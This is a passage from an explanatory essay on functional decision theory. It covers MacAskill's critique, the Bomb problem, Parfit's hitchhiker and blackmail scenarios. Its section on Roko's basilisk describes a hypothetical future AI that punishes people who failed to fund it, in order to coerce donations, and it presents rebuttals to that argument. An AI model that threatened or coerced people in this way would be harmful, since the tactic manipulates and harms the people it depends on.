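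In practice, Fiona may not know which kind of predictor she is facing. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it models her with 99% accuracy and a 90% chance that it looks only at her eye colour. Then *d* is 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. One-boxing gains her $98,000 on average and costs her $1,000, so she one-boxes. With prizes this unequal, she needs only slightly more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the predictor is modelling her. She can therefore one-box against Neal's realistic predictors without being sure that they count as modelling her, provided she thinks there is a reasonable chance that they do.

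### Scots and English

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Fiona's choice shouldn't depend on how the predictor works. Suppose Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor goes by nationality. It may know nothing else about Fiona, and it doesn't run or represent her decision procedure, so FDT seems to tell her to take both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate it.

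Several commenters replied that two-boxing is right here. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody English, an English person who one-boxes gets nothing. One commenter added that EDT might also recommend two-boxing, which seems correct. Once Eve knows she is English, one-boxing gives her no further evidence about a prediction based only on nationality, so she takes both boxes too.

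MacAskill could restore the disagreement by using a trait the agent can't observe in herself. Eve would then one-box and Fiona would two-box. The case would resemble the smoking lesion problem, with money in place of health. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the critique, suggested that FDT's supporters could accept this result. MacAskill answers that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

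This answer works against anyone who one-boxes only because one-boxers leave rich, since they also leave rich when the predictor uses a hidden trait. A supporter of FDT who two-boxes in that case but one-boxes in the standard problem must also claim that only the standard problem's correlation would survive a change in the agent's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim, but it concerns what depends on the decision, and the table of winnings doesn't establish it.

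Demski was more sympathetic to the objection than most who replied. He agreed that FDT seems to two-box more often than its supporters would like. He pointed to simple formal versions of FDT that fail in the problem Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent has enough computing power to work out the forecast before choosing. Such an agent can treat the forecast as settled and take both boxes, and a predictor who expects this leaves the opaque box empty. An agent can therefore do worse by knowing too much about the predictor, which is almost the reverse of the misreading.

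He also doubted that nationality is always irrelevant. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influenced how they think about such problems. If you are one of them and imagine deciding differently, perhaps you should imagine the rest of that 10% doing so too. This would slightly change the statistics on Scots, though perhaps not enough to change the forecast.

MacAskill's other examples are harder to classify. One predictor knows how you have acted in the past. If your earlier choices came from the same reasoning you are using now, they seem to count by Fiona's argument about the gym. Another predictor paints the transparent box green, knowing that green is your favourite colour and that you will struggle to leave the box behind. This predictor could be using a crude model of how you decide or merely a fact about your tastes, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule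 for telling which.

### A sharp change in the advice

MacAskill develops this difficulty into an argument about borderline cases. He imagines a physical condition, S, that inclines people to one-box and also, by some blind process, puts money in their opaque boxes. Fiona treats S like the lesion and takes both boxes. In a second case, someone sees that S will make people one-box and fills their boxes. MacAskill assumes that FDT would now favour one-boxing, and asks why it should matter that the influence passes through another person, who might understand only part of what they were doing, or none of it. One could also make S gradually more complicated until it resembled a predictor, and at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice.

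One reply, from a MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, was that adding an observer needn't change Fiona's decision to take both boxes, because S still comes before that decision and doesn't depend on it. This answers the first version of the argument if S is something like a lesion. It works less well if S is the part of the brain that makes the decision, because examining that part to work out what it will do is a way of modelling the decision.

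Others replied by defending sharp changes in general. If one hotel gradually raises its price, at some point a tiny increase will make you book the other. Demski noted that CDT has such thresholds too. If a coin decides which of two causal structures you are in, a slight change in the coin's bias can change which option is best under CDT.

These comparisons are fair but limited. When two hotels cost almost the same, it hardly matters which you choose, but in MacAskill's series the stakes could change suddenly too. If S doesn't depend on Fiona's decision function, two-boxing is better by $1,000. If S amounts to a 99% accurate model of it, one-boxing is better by $979,000. Uncertainty about which case she is in would make the change gradual, as in the calculation about eye colour. But if she knew every physical fact about S, the change would be gradual only if dependence itself came in degrees,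 and FDT has no agreed way to measure degrees of dependence.

### Finding out what depends on what

Judea Pearl showed how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment. For example, you can find out whether a sprinkler makes a path slippery by turning it on at random times and checking the path. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no such method for subjunctive dependence. They call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's kind of graph is even the right tool.

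An experiment like the one with the sprinkler wouldn't help Fiona. If she lets a coin choose her act, she learns what happens when a coin decides, which isn't what she wants to know.

Ordinary logic doesn't help either, because anything follows from a contradiction. If Fiona's function in fact outputs "one-box", then "if it outputs 'two-box', I will get a billion dollars" counts as true, and so does "if it outputs 'two-box', I will get nothing". MacAskill adds that a world with different arithmetic would presumably have different laws of nature, and perhaps no atoms. But Fiona is supposed to imagine a world like ours except that one box is empty.

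MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes. A foreign calculator might work like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different functions if it means what it means to us. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines themselves settles which description is correct. Under a loose enough way of matching physical states to steps in a calculation, some part of the American economy might even count as computing Fiona's decision function. She would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

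One commenter replied that the calculators' outputs correspond one to one, and that this is enough. If the simulation answers in French, Fiona can still compare a world where the outputs are "one-box" and "une boîte" with a world where they are "two-box" and "deux boîtes". This answers the objection about minus signs but not the one about the economy, which is that too many things would correspond. Demski accepted that a satisfactory theory would have to rule out such matches, and called finding such a theory a main obstacle.

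Demski didn't think rival theories escape the problem altogether. He imagined a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself, which cooperates whenever the robot does. The robot might find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two run on separate computers with no causal link. If so, the usual methods for learning about causes might pick up some subjunctive dependence by accident, though Demski admits that this isn't a principled foundation.

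Researchers have made partial progress. Demski describes a model based on provability logic, the mathematics of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Even when an agent is certain to do one thing, the model gives it a well-defined set of alternatives to compare, based on what the agent can prove. Demski also credits logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. So far it had produced only something closer to Eve's method, which works from how things probably are *given* that the program has a certain output. *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* quotes Nate Soares as recalling that Dai preferred to look for a solution of this evidential kind, and that this was one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper.

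MacDermott and colleagues proposed updateless EDT as a substitute in 2023, but it avoids the problem instead of solving it. The broader dispute has continued on LessWrong, where posts linking to MacAskill's critique were still appearing in July 2026, including *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory*.

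## Choosing an answer and choosing a decision procedure

Knowing everything that depends on her decision function helps Fiona only if she asks the right question about it. Under FDT, she asks what the function should output, but readers often think she asks which function to have. On that misreading, FDT is about what sort of agent to be, or how to program one, and doesn't settle what she should do now.

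People who like the theory make this mistake too. The first principle in a January 2020 LessWrong post meant to clear up confusion about FDT was that decision theory is about what source code you should be running, not what you should choose. The principle does show, as the author intended, that FDT doesn't need backward causation, since your source code existed before the predictor looked at you. The author concluded that FDT is just what you get when you use CDT to pick your source code before the game begins.

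Readers raised two difficulties. The first is that people have no control over their source code, yet FDT is supposed to apply to them. The second is that you would have to choose your source code using the code you already have, which you would have had to choose using still earlier code, and so on.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he disagreed with the principle. He said that when an agent following a theory like FDT makes a decision, its algorithm stays the same and the agent chooses only the output. It does this by running the algorithm, which compares the options and picks the best.

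He did accept that philosophers who argue about decision theory are arguing about which algorithm a rational agent would have. But an agent doesn't have to answer that question to act. Engineers can argue about the best design for a calculator, but a calculator adding 6288 and 1048 isn't choosing a design.

The two readings can also lead to different choices. Suppose a predictor models Carl on Monday and fills the boxes. On Tuesday, before he chooses, someone offers to rewrite his source code however he likes. By CDT's standards, the best new code would one-box against every predictor who examines him from then on, because the code would cause their forecasts, but it would two-box against Monday's predictor, whose forecast it can't affect. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT implies that agents should stop using it in future problems but keep using it in any already under way. Fiona, whom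 the predictor also modelled on Monday, one-boxes on Tuesday. Using CDT to choose source code therefore leads to one-boxing, as Fiona does, only if the code is chosen before the predictor examines the agent.

### A predictor who rewards alphabetical order

In the same comment, Yudkowsky contrasted two predictors. One acts on its prediction of what the agent will choose. The other inspects how the agent chooses and rewards only agents who take whichever option comes first in the alphabet.

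Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, Left or Right. One predictor has set aside $1,000,000 for anyone the predictor expects to press Left. Fiona, who follows FDT, presses Left and gets the money, and so does an agent who always decides alphabetically. A second predictor has set aside the same sum for anyone who decides alphabetically. Fiona gets nothing from this predictor, even if she presses Left, because she would have chosen it by comparing payoffs. No output of her decision function would earn her the money. She would need to have had a different function, and FDT doesn't treat that as one of her options.

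If someone offered in advance to turn her into an alphabetical agent, FDT would recommend accepting, as long as she didn't lose more in other situations than she gained. Accepting would be an ordinary act with good effects. Yudkowsky agrees that the alphabetical procedure would then be the useful one to have, but he still calls it irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT agents end up richest to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition because the predictor doesn't care why anyone one-boxes. A problem is unfair if a mind reader pays people for following EDT, or because they would two-box in some other problem. The claim has to be limited because no theory can guarantee that its followers end up richest in every problem, since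 someone can always punish them for following it.

They know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that their definition of fairness has a gap. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on the agent's act, yet Fiona always loses and Carl may win. They think we should compare Fiona's result with Carl's in a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Carl does. But they have no general rule for finding the matching game, so "fair" still lacks an exact definition.

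MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that doing best in a class of problems nobody can define is a weak argument for FDT. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes further in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), arguing that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way as a law that punishes believers in FDT, because both tie the agent's money to a judgement about a decision problem.

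Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered that an agent can choose what she does without choosing the procedure she uses to decide. This answer depends on the correct reading of FDT. If agents did choose their procedures, a predictor that rewards deciding by alphabetical order would be rewarding a choice like any other, and FDT would lose to alphabetical order in a fair problem.

### Imagining a different function

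Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a version of the theory, which they call FDT′, that works as the misreading describes. An agent using FDT′ goes through a list of decision functions, works out how well she would do with each one in place of her own, and does what the best of them would do. FDT′ seems to avoid counterpossibles because the agent imagines having used a different function, which is possible, rather than the same function giving a different output on the same input, which is not.

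Newcomb's problem shows why this doesn't help. Let *d* be the agent's real function, which searches the list but isn't on it. Suppose the list contains *f*₁, which one-boxes, and *f*₂, which two-boxes. The predictor has modelled *d*.

If the agent imagines using *f*₁ and changes nothing else, the predictor's model of *d* gives the same forecast as before. The opaque box is then equally likely to be full under *f*₁ and *f*₂, so *f*₂ yields $1,000 more and she takes both boxes, like Carl. To reach Fiona's answer, she has to imagine that the predictor's model of *d* behaves like *f*₁. But *d* has only one output in this problem, so for at least one function on the list she is imagining something impossible and again has to evaluate a counterpossible.

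In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz proposes a more modest supposition, that the agent is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option in this problem. This supposition isn't impossible, since such agents exist. It would work in Newcomb's problem, since a predictor who had examined a different kind of agent would have made a different forecast. It would work less well with a twin who independently came to reason as she does, because that twin would have been the same even if she had been a different kind of agent. Fiona cooperates with the twin because she imagines a change in the function they share.

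In Schwarz's example Procreation, imagining a change in a shared function seems to leave the agent worse off. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having a child would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have a child", he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having one.

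An engineer designing only the son would make him stay childless, because the son's design could not affect what his father did. So the output FDT recommends can differ from the disposition that would be best for the agent. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives here than CDT agents. That is true of the sons, but a CDT son does well only because his father followed FDT, since a father who followed CDT would have had no son.

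### Acting as if one had precommitted

The proponents' own wording encourages the misreading because it sounds like advice about what kind of agent to be. The abstract of Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript says that evidential and causal agents would "choose to imitate" a timeless one on many problems if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents can "adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly", that they always act as they would have precommitted to act, and that there can be benefits to being a certain "kind of agent". They also ask readers to imagine learning that a beloved daughter follows FDT, which they say would be great news on any theory.

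Yet early in the paper they state the correct question: "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" They contrast it with asking what would happen if the agent used a different process. The abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* likewise describes FDT agents as considering which *output* of their decision function would be best.

The remarks about precommitment describe which act Fiona chooses, not how she chooses it. To precommit is to bind yourself in advance, as Carl would pay to do before the predictor studies him. Fiona can face Newcomb's problem without warning and reach the same act by working out the best output on the spot. The description holds only in fair problems. Before meeting the alphabetical predictor, she would have wanted to bind herself to a different way of deciding, and afterwards no choice of hers can make up for not having done so.

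A footnote in the 2017 paper describes a preferred version of FDT in which the function outputs a policy, a complete list of what to do on each possible observation. The agent then looks up her actual observation in the list. This blurs the line between choosing an answer and choosing a decision procedure a little more, because a policy looks very much like a disposition. But the function that produces the policy is still fixed, and the agent is still choosing its output.

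Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should be rational to behave predictably as though you had. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, reject this inference. They accept that a rational agent may want to bind herself to an act today but, if she doesn't, do the opposite tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory of action recommends, and causal decision theory doesn't recommend its own continued use.

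### Good dispositions and bad acts

The critics' main objection starts from the same distinction between a disposition and an act. MacAskill points out that we can evaluate characters, rules and ways of deciding as well as acts, and that the best rule, for example, may not lead to the best act. In chess, checkmate decides who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules of thumb about openings and the value of rooks.

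MacAskill suggests evaluating everything by CDT's standard and calls the result Global CDT. On this view, defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but the right sort of person to be may still be one who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what she is like and decide whether to deal with her. MacAskill thinks this captures what is attractive about FDT without its problems.

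MacAskill says that which theory he would want his daughter to follow depends on what the world is like. If she might have a gene for cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. If the world burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she followed any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no single theory is the best one to have in every world, which is why they need the restriction to fair problems.

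In 2023, Bentham's Bulldog, a critic of FDT, debated the theory online with a defender called Heighn. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* reduces their dispute to four points. The first is whether it can be rational to act differently from the type of agent it is best to be. Bentham's Bulldog holds that it can, and that decision theory is about the act. On this view, the wealth of FDT agents shows only that they have a profitable disposition.

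### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's example Bomb makes the gap as wide as possible. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted you would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, you are happy, and nobody will ever predict you again.

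CDT and EDT tell you to take Right. FDT tells you to take Left. The costs look very different before the forecast and after it:

| What you do on seeing the bomb | Cost as seen before the forecast | Cost as seen facing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Right | Almost exactly $100 | $100 |
| Take Left | A chance of 1 in 10²⁴ of burning to death | Burning to death |

Suppose you value survival at $1,000,000, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use in Death in Damascus. Before the forecast, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of $1,000,000 ÷ 10²⁴, or a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar. A policy of taking Right costs about $100. Left is the better policy unless you value your life at more than $100 × 10²⁴, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If all eight billion people on Earth faced the problem once every second, the predictor would make a mistake about once in four million years.

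Once the bomb is in front of you, taking Left costs you $1,000,000 and taking Right costs you $100, so Left is worse by $999,900. You know the outcome of each choice, so neither is a gamble.

MacAskill bases the objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain what state the world is in and what each option will bring, you should take the option with the best result. FDT violates this principle in Bomb, and MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy it. Fiona violates it because she doesn't rule out the possibilities in which Left is empty, just as she didn't rule out the empty box when she saw two full ones.

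As a commenter on MacAskill's critique noticed, the example doesn't specify what the *simulated* you sees. The objection requires the simulated you to see a bomb in Left. If it sees an empty Left box instead, it will take Left. The forecast then depends on what you do when Left is empty, and what you do when you see a bomb affects only your own fate, so FDT also recommends taking Right.

The note causes a similar problem. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, observes that if the simulation has to read the same note as you, the predictor must write the note before she knows the forecast it reports. But she could simulate you reading the note, then leave both the note and the bomb if you took Right in the simulation, and neither if you took Left. With these changes the example is coherent, and FDT does recommend Left.

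### Judging by the prior

Abram Demski's reply to MacAskill accepts that verdict. Demski prefers to discuss updateless decision theory, which grew out of Wei Dai's 2009 proposal, because its standard of success is clearer. It judges a policy by its expected value according to the agent's prior, meaning her probabilities before she makes any observations. He adds that nobody should describe a decision problem without also saying how agents predictably get into it. In Bomb, agents get into the problem through a forecast that is almost never wrong, and taking Left has the highest expected value across the possible forecasts.

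MacAskill thinks this standard gives silly results. Suppose your prior is that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then you taste both and find that you prefer hummus. He thinks you clearly shouldn't order avocado because of your prior. Demski answers that, judged by your prior, the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" is better than ordering avocado regardless. In most problems, choosing the best policy leads to the same actions as updating on what you learn. The two differ in cases like Bomb, where what you would do on seeing something affects whether you see it.

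That answers the sandwich objection, but not MacAskill's other complaint that a person facing a bomb has no obvious reason to care how well her policy does in situations she isn't in.

Readers who defended FDT against Bentham's Bulldog tried to give a reason. One used a bet on a fair coin in which you win $2 on heads and lose $1 on tails, so the bet is worth 50 cents to you on average. But if the coin lands tails and nobody can make you pay, under Guaranteed Payoffs you should keep your dollar, and a partner who can predict this won't bet with you. People who honour lost bets accept a loss in one outcome for the sake of the others. The comparison is good, though Bentham's Bulldog can still say that being ready to pay is a useful disposition and that paying, once you have lost, is irrational.

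Other defenders argue that you might be the simulation, in which case taking Left saves the real person $100. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows that she is real, and that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care about the real person's money anyway. The second reply is stronger because it holds even if you can't tell whether you are the simulation.

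Some defenders reply that Bomb hardly counts because the situation almost never arises. Bentham's Bulldog gives another example to which this reply doesn't apply. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes only those she expects to cut off one of their own legs, painfully and for no further benefit, thirty years after waking. She is right 99.9% of the time. If waking is worth *W* to you and keeping your leg is worth *L*, being someone who will cut it off is worth 0.999 × (*W* − *L*), while being someone who won't is worth 0.001 × *W*. The first is larger whenever *W* is slightly more than *L*.

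So thirty years later FDT tells you to cut off your leg. The prediction was correct, and if the people she predicts follow FDT, nearly everyone who is awake will face this choice. Defenders therefore can't dismiss the case as too rare to matter. But they can argue, as they couldn't about the bomb, that almost everyone who cuts off a leg has had thirty years of life that almost everyone who would refuse has missed. Bentham's Bulldog replies that you are already awake, and nothing you do now can make that more likely.

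### A version without impossible worlds

Bentham's Bulldog considers these verdicts the lesser problem. The larger one, he argues, is that FDT gives no verdict, even in Newcomb's problem, unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's algorithm, which predictors almost never do. Without an exact copy, the verdict depends on whether a merely similar function, such as her brother's, would have a different output if the agent's did, and he argues that no fact settles this.

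In the essay, Bentham's Bulldog first counted one academic decision theorist who accepted FDT, Benjamin Levinstein, but reduced the count to zero after learning that Levinstein, who co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*, doesn't accept it.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* presents a version of FDT that doesn't mention impossible worlds. A pragmatic agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for something in the world that performs the same computation as her decision process, perhaps with different labels for the inputs and outputs, as with MacAskill's two calculators. She judges this by ordinary means, such as comparing code, testing both processes on many inputs or checking a predictor's record. If she finds a probable match, she works out which policy would do best if the match followed it too, allowing for the chance that she is mistaken. She adopts that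 policy only if it does better than CDT's act.

This agent one-boxes when the predictor simulates her and two-boxes when the predictor checks a gene. If she could tell whether she was inside the simulation, she would one-box there and two-box in reality. She also has no reason to worry that part of the American economy might match her brain, unless someone can show her a match she could use.

The proposal answers the objection that FDT never gives advice, at least where a match is easy to find. But much then depends on the agent's skill at finding matches, and two reasonable agents may act differently in the same problem. The agent also still has to suppose that the matching process would follow whatever policy she considers. The proposal gives her practical grounds for supposing this but does not explain what makes it true.

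This argument doesn't make Bomb easier to accept, and its author doesn't claim that it does. The author compares the problem to a ransom demand and treats the explosion as a consequence of following a policy that works well in nearly every other case. In the author's words, "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". On this account, calling a choice "rational" can't settle which side is right.

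### Commitment as a separate subject

In another July 2026 post, on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, the author proposes a truce in which FDT's supporters call their subject commitment theory instead of decision theory. Everyone agrees that it is sometimes worth binding yourself in advance. So you could make one general commitment now to act in whatever way it would have been good to have committed yourself to. Decision theory would still cover which acts are rational, while commitment theory would cover how to make your future self act irrationally when that would be beneficial.

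The author claims that this gives the same recommendations as FDT while sounding much less strange, and tests it on a version of Bomb in which the right-hand box holds a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. The person in the story weeps and reaches for the right-hand box, but then takes the left-hand one out of loyalty to a past self. Taking it is still terrible, but nobody has to call it the rational choice. The author admits that whether a real person could keep such a commitment is an empirical question.

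The new framing makes FDT's advice easy to understand, but it is close to the misreading because it has you choose a disposition once and then live with it. You make a commitment at a particular time, and a predictor might have examined you before then. The author replies that nobody has been predicting us closely enough for this to matter, which is probably true of most people. Fiona doesn't need that reply, because she never made a commitment. She takes the left-hand box because that is the result of the calculation she runs in front of the bomb. The author also thinks the original view is closer to the truth than the new framing.

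The truce would also give up the claim that the critics dispute. Bentham's Bulldog grants that being disposed to take Left makes you better off in expectation, so Bomb would be no objection to FDT if FDT were only a theory of which dispositions to have. A defender who answers Bomb by saying that FDT is only about dispositions has adopted the misreading. Critics make the same mistake when they treat FDT as advice on how to program an AI, although they are right that the wealth of FDT agents doesn't by itself prove that their acts are rational.

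Under FDT, you should take Left *now*, even though you can see the bomb, because that is the best output of the function you are running. MacAskill, Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog understand this and reject it. Schwarz discusses a similar case in which paying a blackmailer $1 would save you from ruin. He says that refusing would be insane, but concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

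## Giving in to threats

Schwarz complains that an FDT agent won't pay a blackmailer even to save herself from ruin. Some readers have believed the reverse, that an agent who takes predictors seriously must pay everyone who threatens her, because anyone who can foresee her choices can use them against her. (A threat here is a conditional promise to harm the agent, made to get something from her.) This misreading comes mostly from an internet controversy that began in 2010, and partly from a well-known problem in which FDT does tell the agent to hand over money she could safely keep.

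### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a powerful and benevolent future AI might punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their spare income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would make people give more, which would make such an AI more likely to exist. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it would supposedly put you in danger. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, the site's own account, Roko meant it as an objection to Yudkowsky's ideas about what goals an AI should have, and used TDT as a premise.

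In the account's example, Alice lives before Bob, but she knows his source code and can work out what he will do. Bob may reward her if she has left him a large sum of money and punish her if she hasn't. If Bob follows CDT, Alice has no reason to fear punishment, because her decision is in the past by the time he exists and punishing her would use up resources without gaining him anything. If Bob follows TDT, he may reason that his decision also determines what Alice finds when she models him. Being someone who punishes could then be worth the resources, because it could make her pay.

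But Alice can follow TDT too. If her decision function outputs "refuse", Bob gains nothing from being someone who punishes, and he knows this if he can model her. She does better with that output than with "pay", so TDT gives her a reason to refuse, just as it may give Bob a reason to threaten.

Yudkowsky made this point in 2010, in an angry comment under Roko's post. He wrote that there was an obvious equilibrium in which you accept mutually beneficial deals and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail", meaning blackmail by someone with no causal influence on you. He also warned readers, in capital letters, not to think about such blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He admitted that nobody had worked out TDT well enough to prove that the equilibrium existed. Then he deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. Many outsiders took the warning and the ban as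 proof that people on LessWrong accepted the argument.

David Auerbach's article in *Slate*, which *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* dates to July 2014, misreads TDT by assuming that its followers would give in to threats. Auerbach wrote that if you have committed yourself to TDT, thinking about this sort of trade "literally makes it more likely to happen", and that people who don't accept the underlying theories are in no danger. *A few misconceptions* replies that other users promptly rejected Roko's main points.

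In 2014 Yudkowsky gave a further reason why the threat would fail. The AI would do best if people believed it would punish them and it then didn't. A person could rule that out only with very detailed knowledge of how the AI decides, which he thought nobody on Earth had. In FDT's terms, a person's vague idea of a future AI would be the same whether or not the AI went on to punish anyone, so the idea doesn't subjunctively depend on the AI's decision. He also said that he had deleted Roko's post because he feared some unknown variant of the argument might do harm, and that he had never thought Roko was right.

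RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as claiming that under his decision theories "rational agents ignore blackmail threats". This is much closer to the truth than Auerbach's version but too simple, because under FDT an agent should sometimes pay.

### A ride out of the desert

The best-known problem in which FDT pays is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left to die would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once she has reached the city, should she pay?

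Carl (who follows CDT) and Eve (who follows EDT) both refuse to pay, because they are already safe and paying would only make them $1,000 poorer. But they could foresee this in the desert, so they couldn't honestly promise to pay, and the driver would almost certainly have left them there. Fiona, who follows FDT, pays. Her promise in the desert is honest only if she would pay in the city, and the driver's judgement depends on whether it is honest.

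If she is someone who pays, the driver believes her 99% of the time and she loses $1,000, and the driver wrongly leaves her to die 1% of the time. If she is someone who refuses, she dies 99% of the time and gets a free ride 1% of the time. Her expected losses are:

Pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Paying would still be better with a much worse judge of character. At these stakes, any accuracy above about 50.03% is enough.

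Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people would pay the driver but would take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have the same structure. They suspect that the stories affect people's intuitions, since death in the desert is vivid and refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life.

Fiona gives the driver $1,000 even though nobody can force her to, but this doesn't make her an easy target for blackmail. Being ready to pay the driver gets her rescued, while being ready to pay a blackmailer who can predict her would get her threatened.

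### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference with a problem they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and the agent. She has written a computer program that will publish the information, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, it will stop only if the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the agent perfectly, and she starts the program if and only if she foresees that the agent would pay. The program then sends the agent a letter explaining the situation.

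Unlike the letter about termites in XOR blackmail, this one contains a threat. The program also removes one of the usual doubts about threats, whether the blackmailer would really harm herself to punish a refusal, because the decision is no longer hers. By starting the program, she risks losing $1,000,000 to gain $1,000. If she cares only about the money, she needs to be more than 99.9% sure of being paid.

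When the letter arrives, Carl reasons that the program is already running, so he can lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000, and he pays. Eve makes the same comparison and also pays. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she sends them both the letter. Yet if she offered them a chance beforehand to bind themselves to refuse, they would pay almost $1,000 for it, because someone bound to refuse never gets a letter.

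Fiona treats the letter as she treated the sight of a full box, by intervening on the output that goes with receiving it. The calculation has two steps:

1. She sets the output to "pay". The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, the letter comes, and Fiona loses $1,000.
2. She sets the output to "refuse". The blackmailer foresees this and never starts the program, so Fiona loses nothing.

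Refusing is better, so Fiona would refuse even after receiving the letter. If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, she never receives it. The calculation describes what she would do if she received it, and the blackmailer leaves her alone because she would refuse.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an earlier version, in which a researcher threatens an artificial agent that trades shares. The researcher has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost them both at least $150 million, and demands $100 million to keep it inactive. Once the researcher has released the virus, CDT again recommends paying. The agent loses $100 million it would have kept if the researcher had expected it to refuse.

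### When Fiona pays

Real blackmailers make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay, and so sends her the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone who would pay always gets the letter. Paying then costs $1,000 for certain, and refusing has an expected cost of *e* × $1,000,000. Refusing is better only when *e* is below 0.001, or 0.1%.

"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" gives an example of a fallible blackmailer who demands $1,000 and has an error rate of 0.0009. Refusing then costs $900 on average, so Fiona, who follows FDT, refuses. If she receives the letter, she knows that the blackmailer has made a rare mistake and that refusing will cost $1,000,000, but she still refuses. She wouldn't want to switch to CDT temporarily either, because she reasons that having an algorithm that would switch would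 make her a tempting target.

They add that she pays if the chance of error is "0.011%", which must be a slip for 0.11%. Refusing would cost $110 on average at 0.011%, far less than the $1,000 demand, and $1,100 at 0.11%.

The same calculation covers blackmailers who don't distinguish well between people who pay and people who refuse. Let *d* be the chance that the letter comes if Fiona's output is "pay", and keep *e* for the chance that it comes if her output is "refuse". Paying costs *d* × $1,000 on average, and refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000.

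| Blackmailer | *d* | *e* | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 1 | 0 | $1,000 | $0 | Refuse |
| Wrong about 0.09% of refusers | 1 | 0.0009 | $1,000 | $900 | Refuse |
| Wrong about 0.11% of refusers | 1 | 0.0011 | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pay |
| Picks one person in twenty at random | 0.05 | 0.05 | $50 | $50,000 | Pay |
| Threatens everybody | 1 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |

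In the last two rows, Fiona's answer has no effect on whether the letter comes, so she pays to avoid the harm, as Carl would. FDT therefore doesn't recommend always paying blackmailers or always refusing them. The more the threat depends on the expectation that she will pay, the stronger her reason to refuse.

### The rule of never yielding

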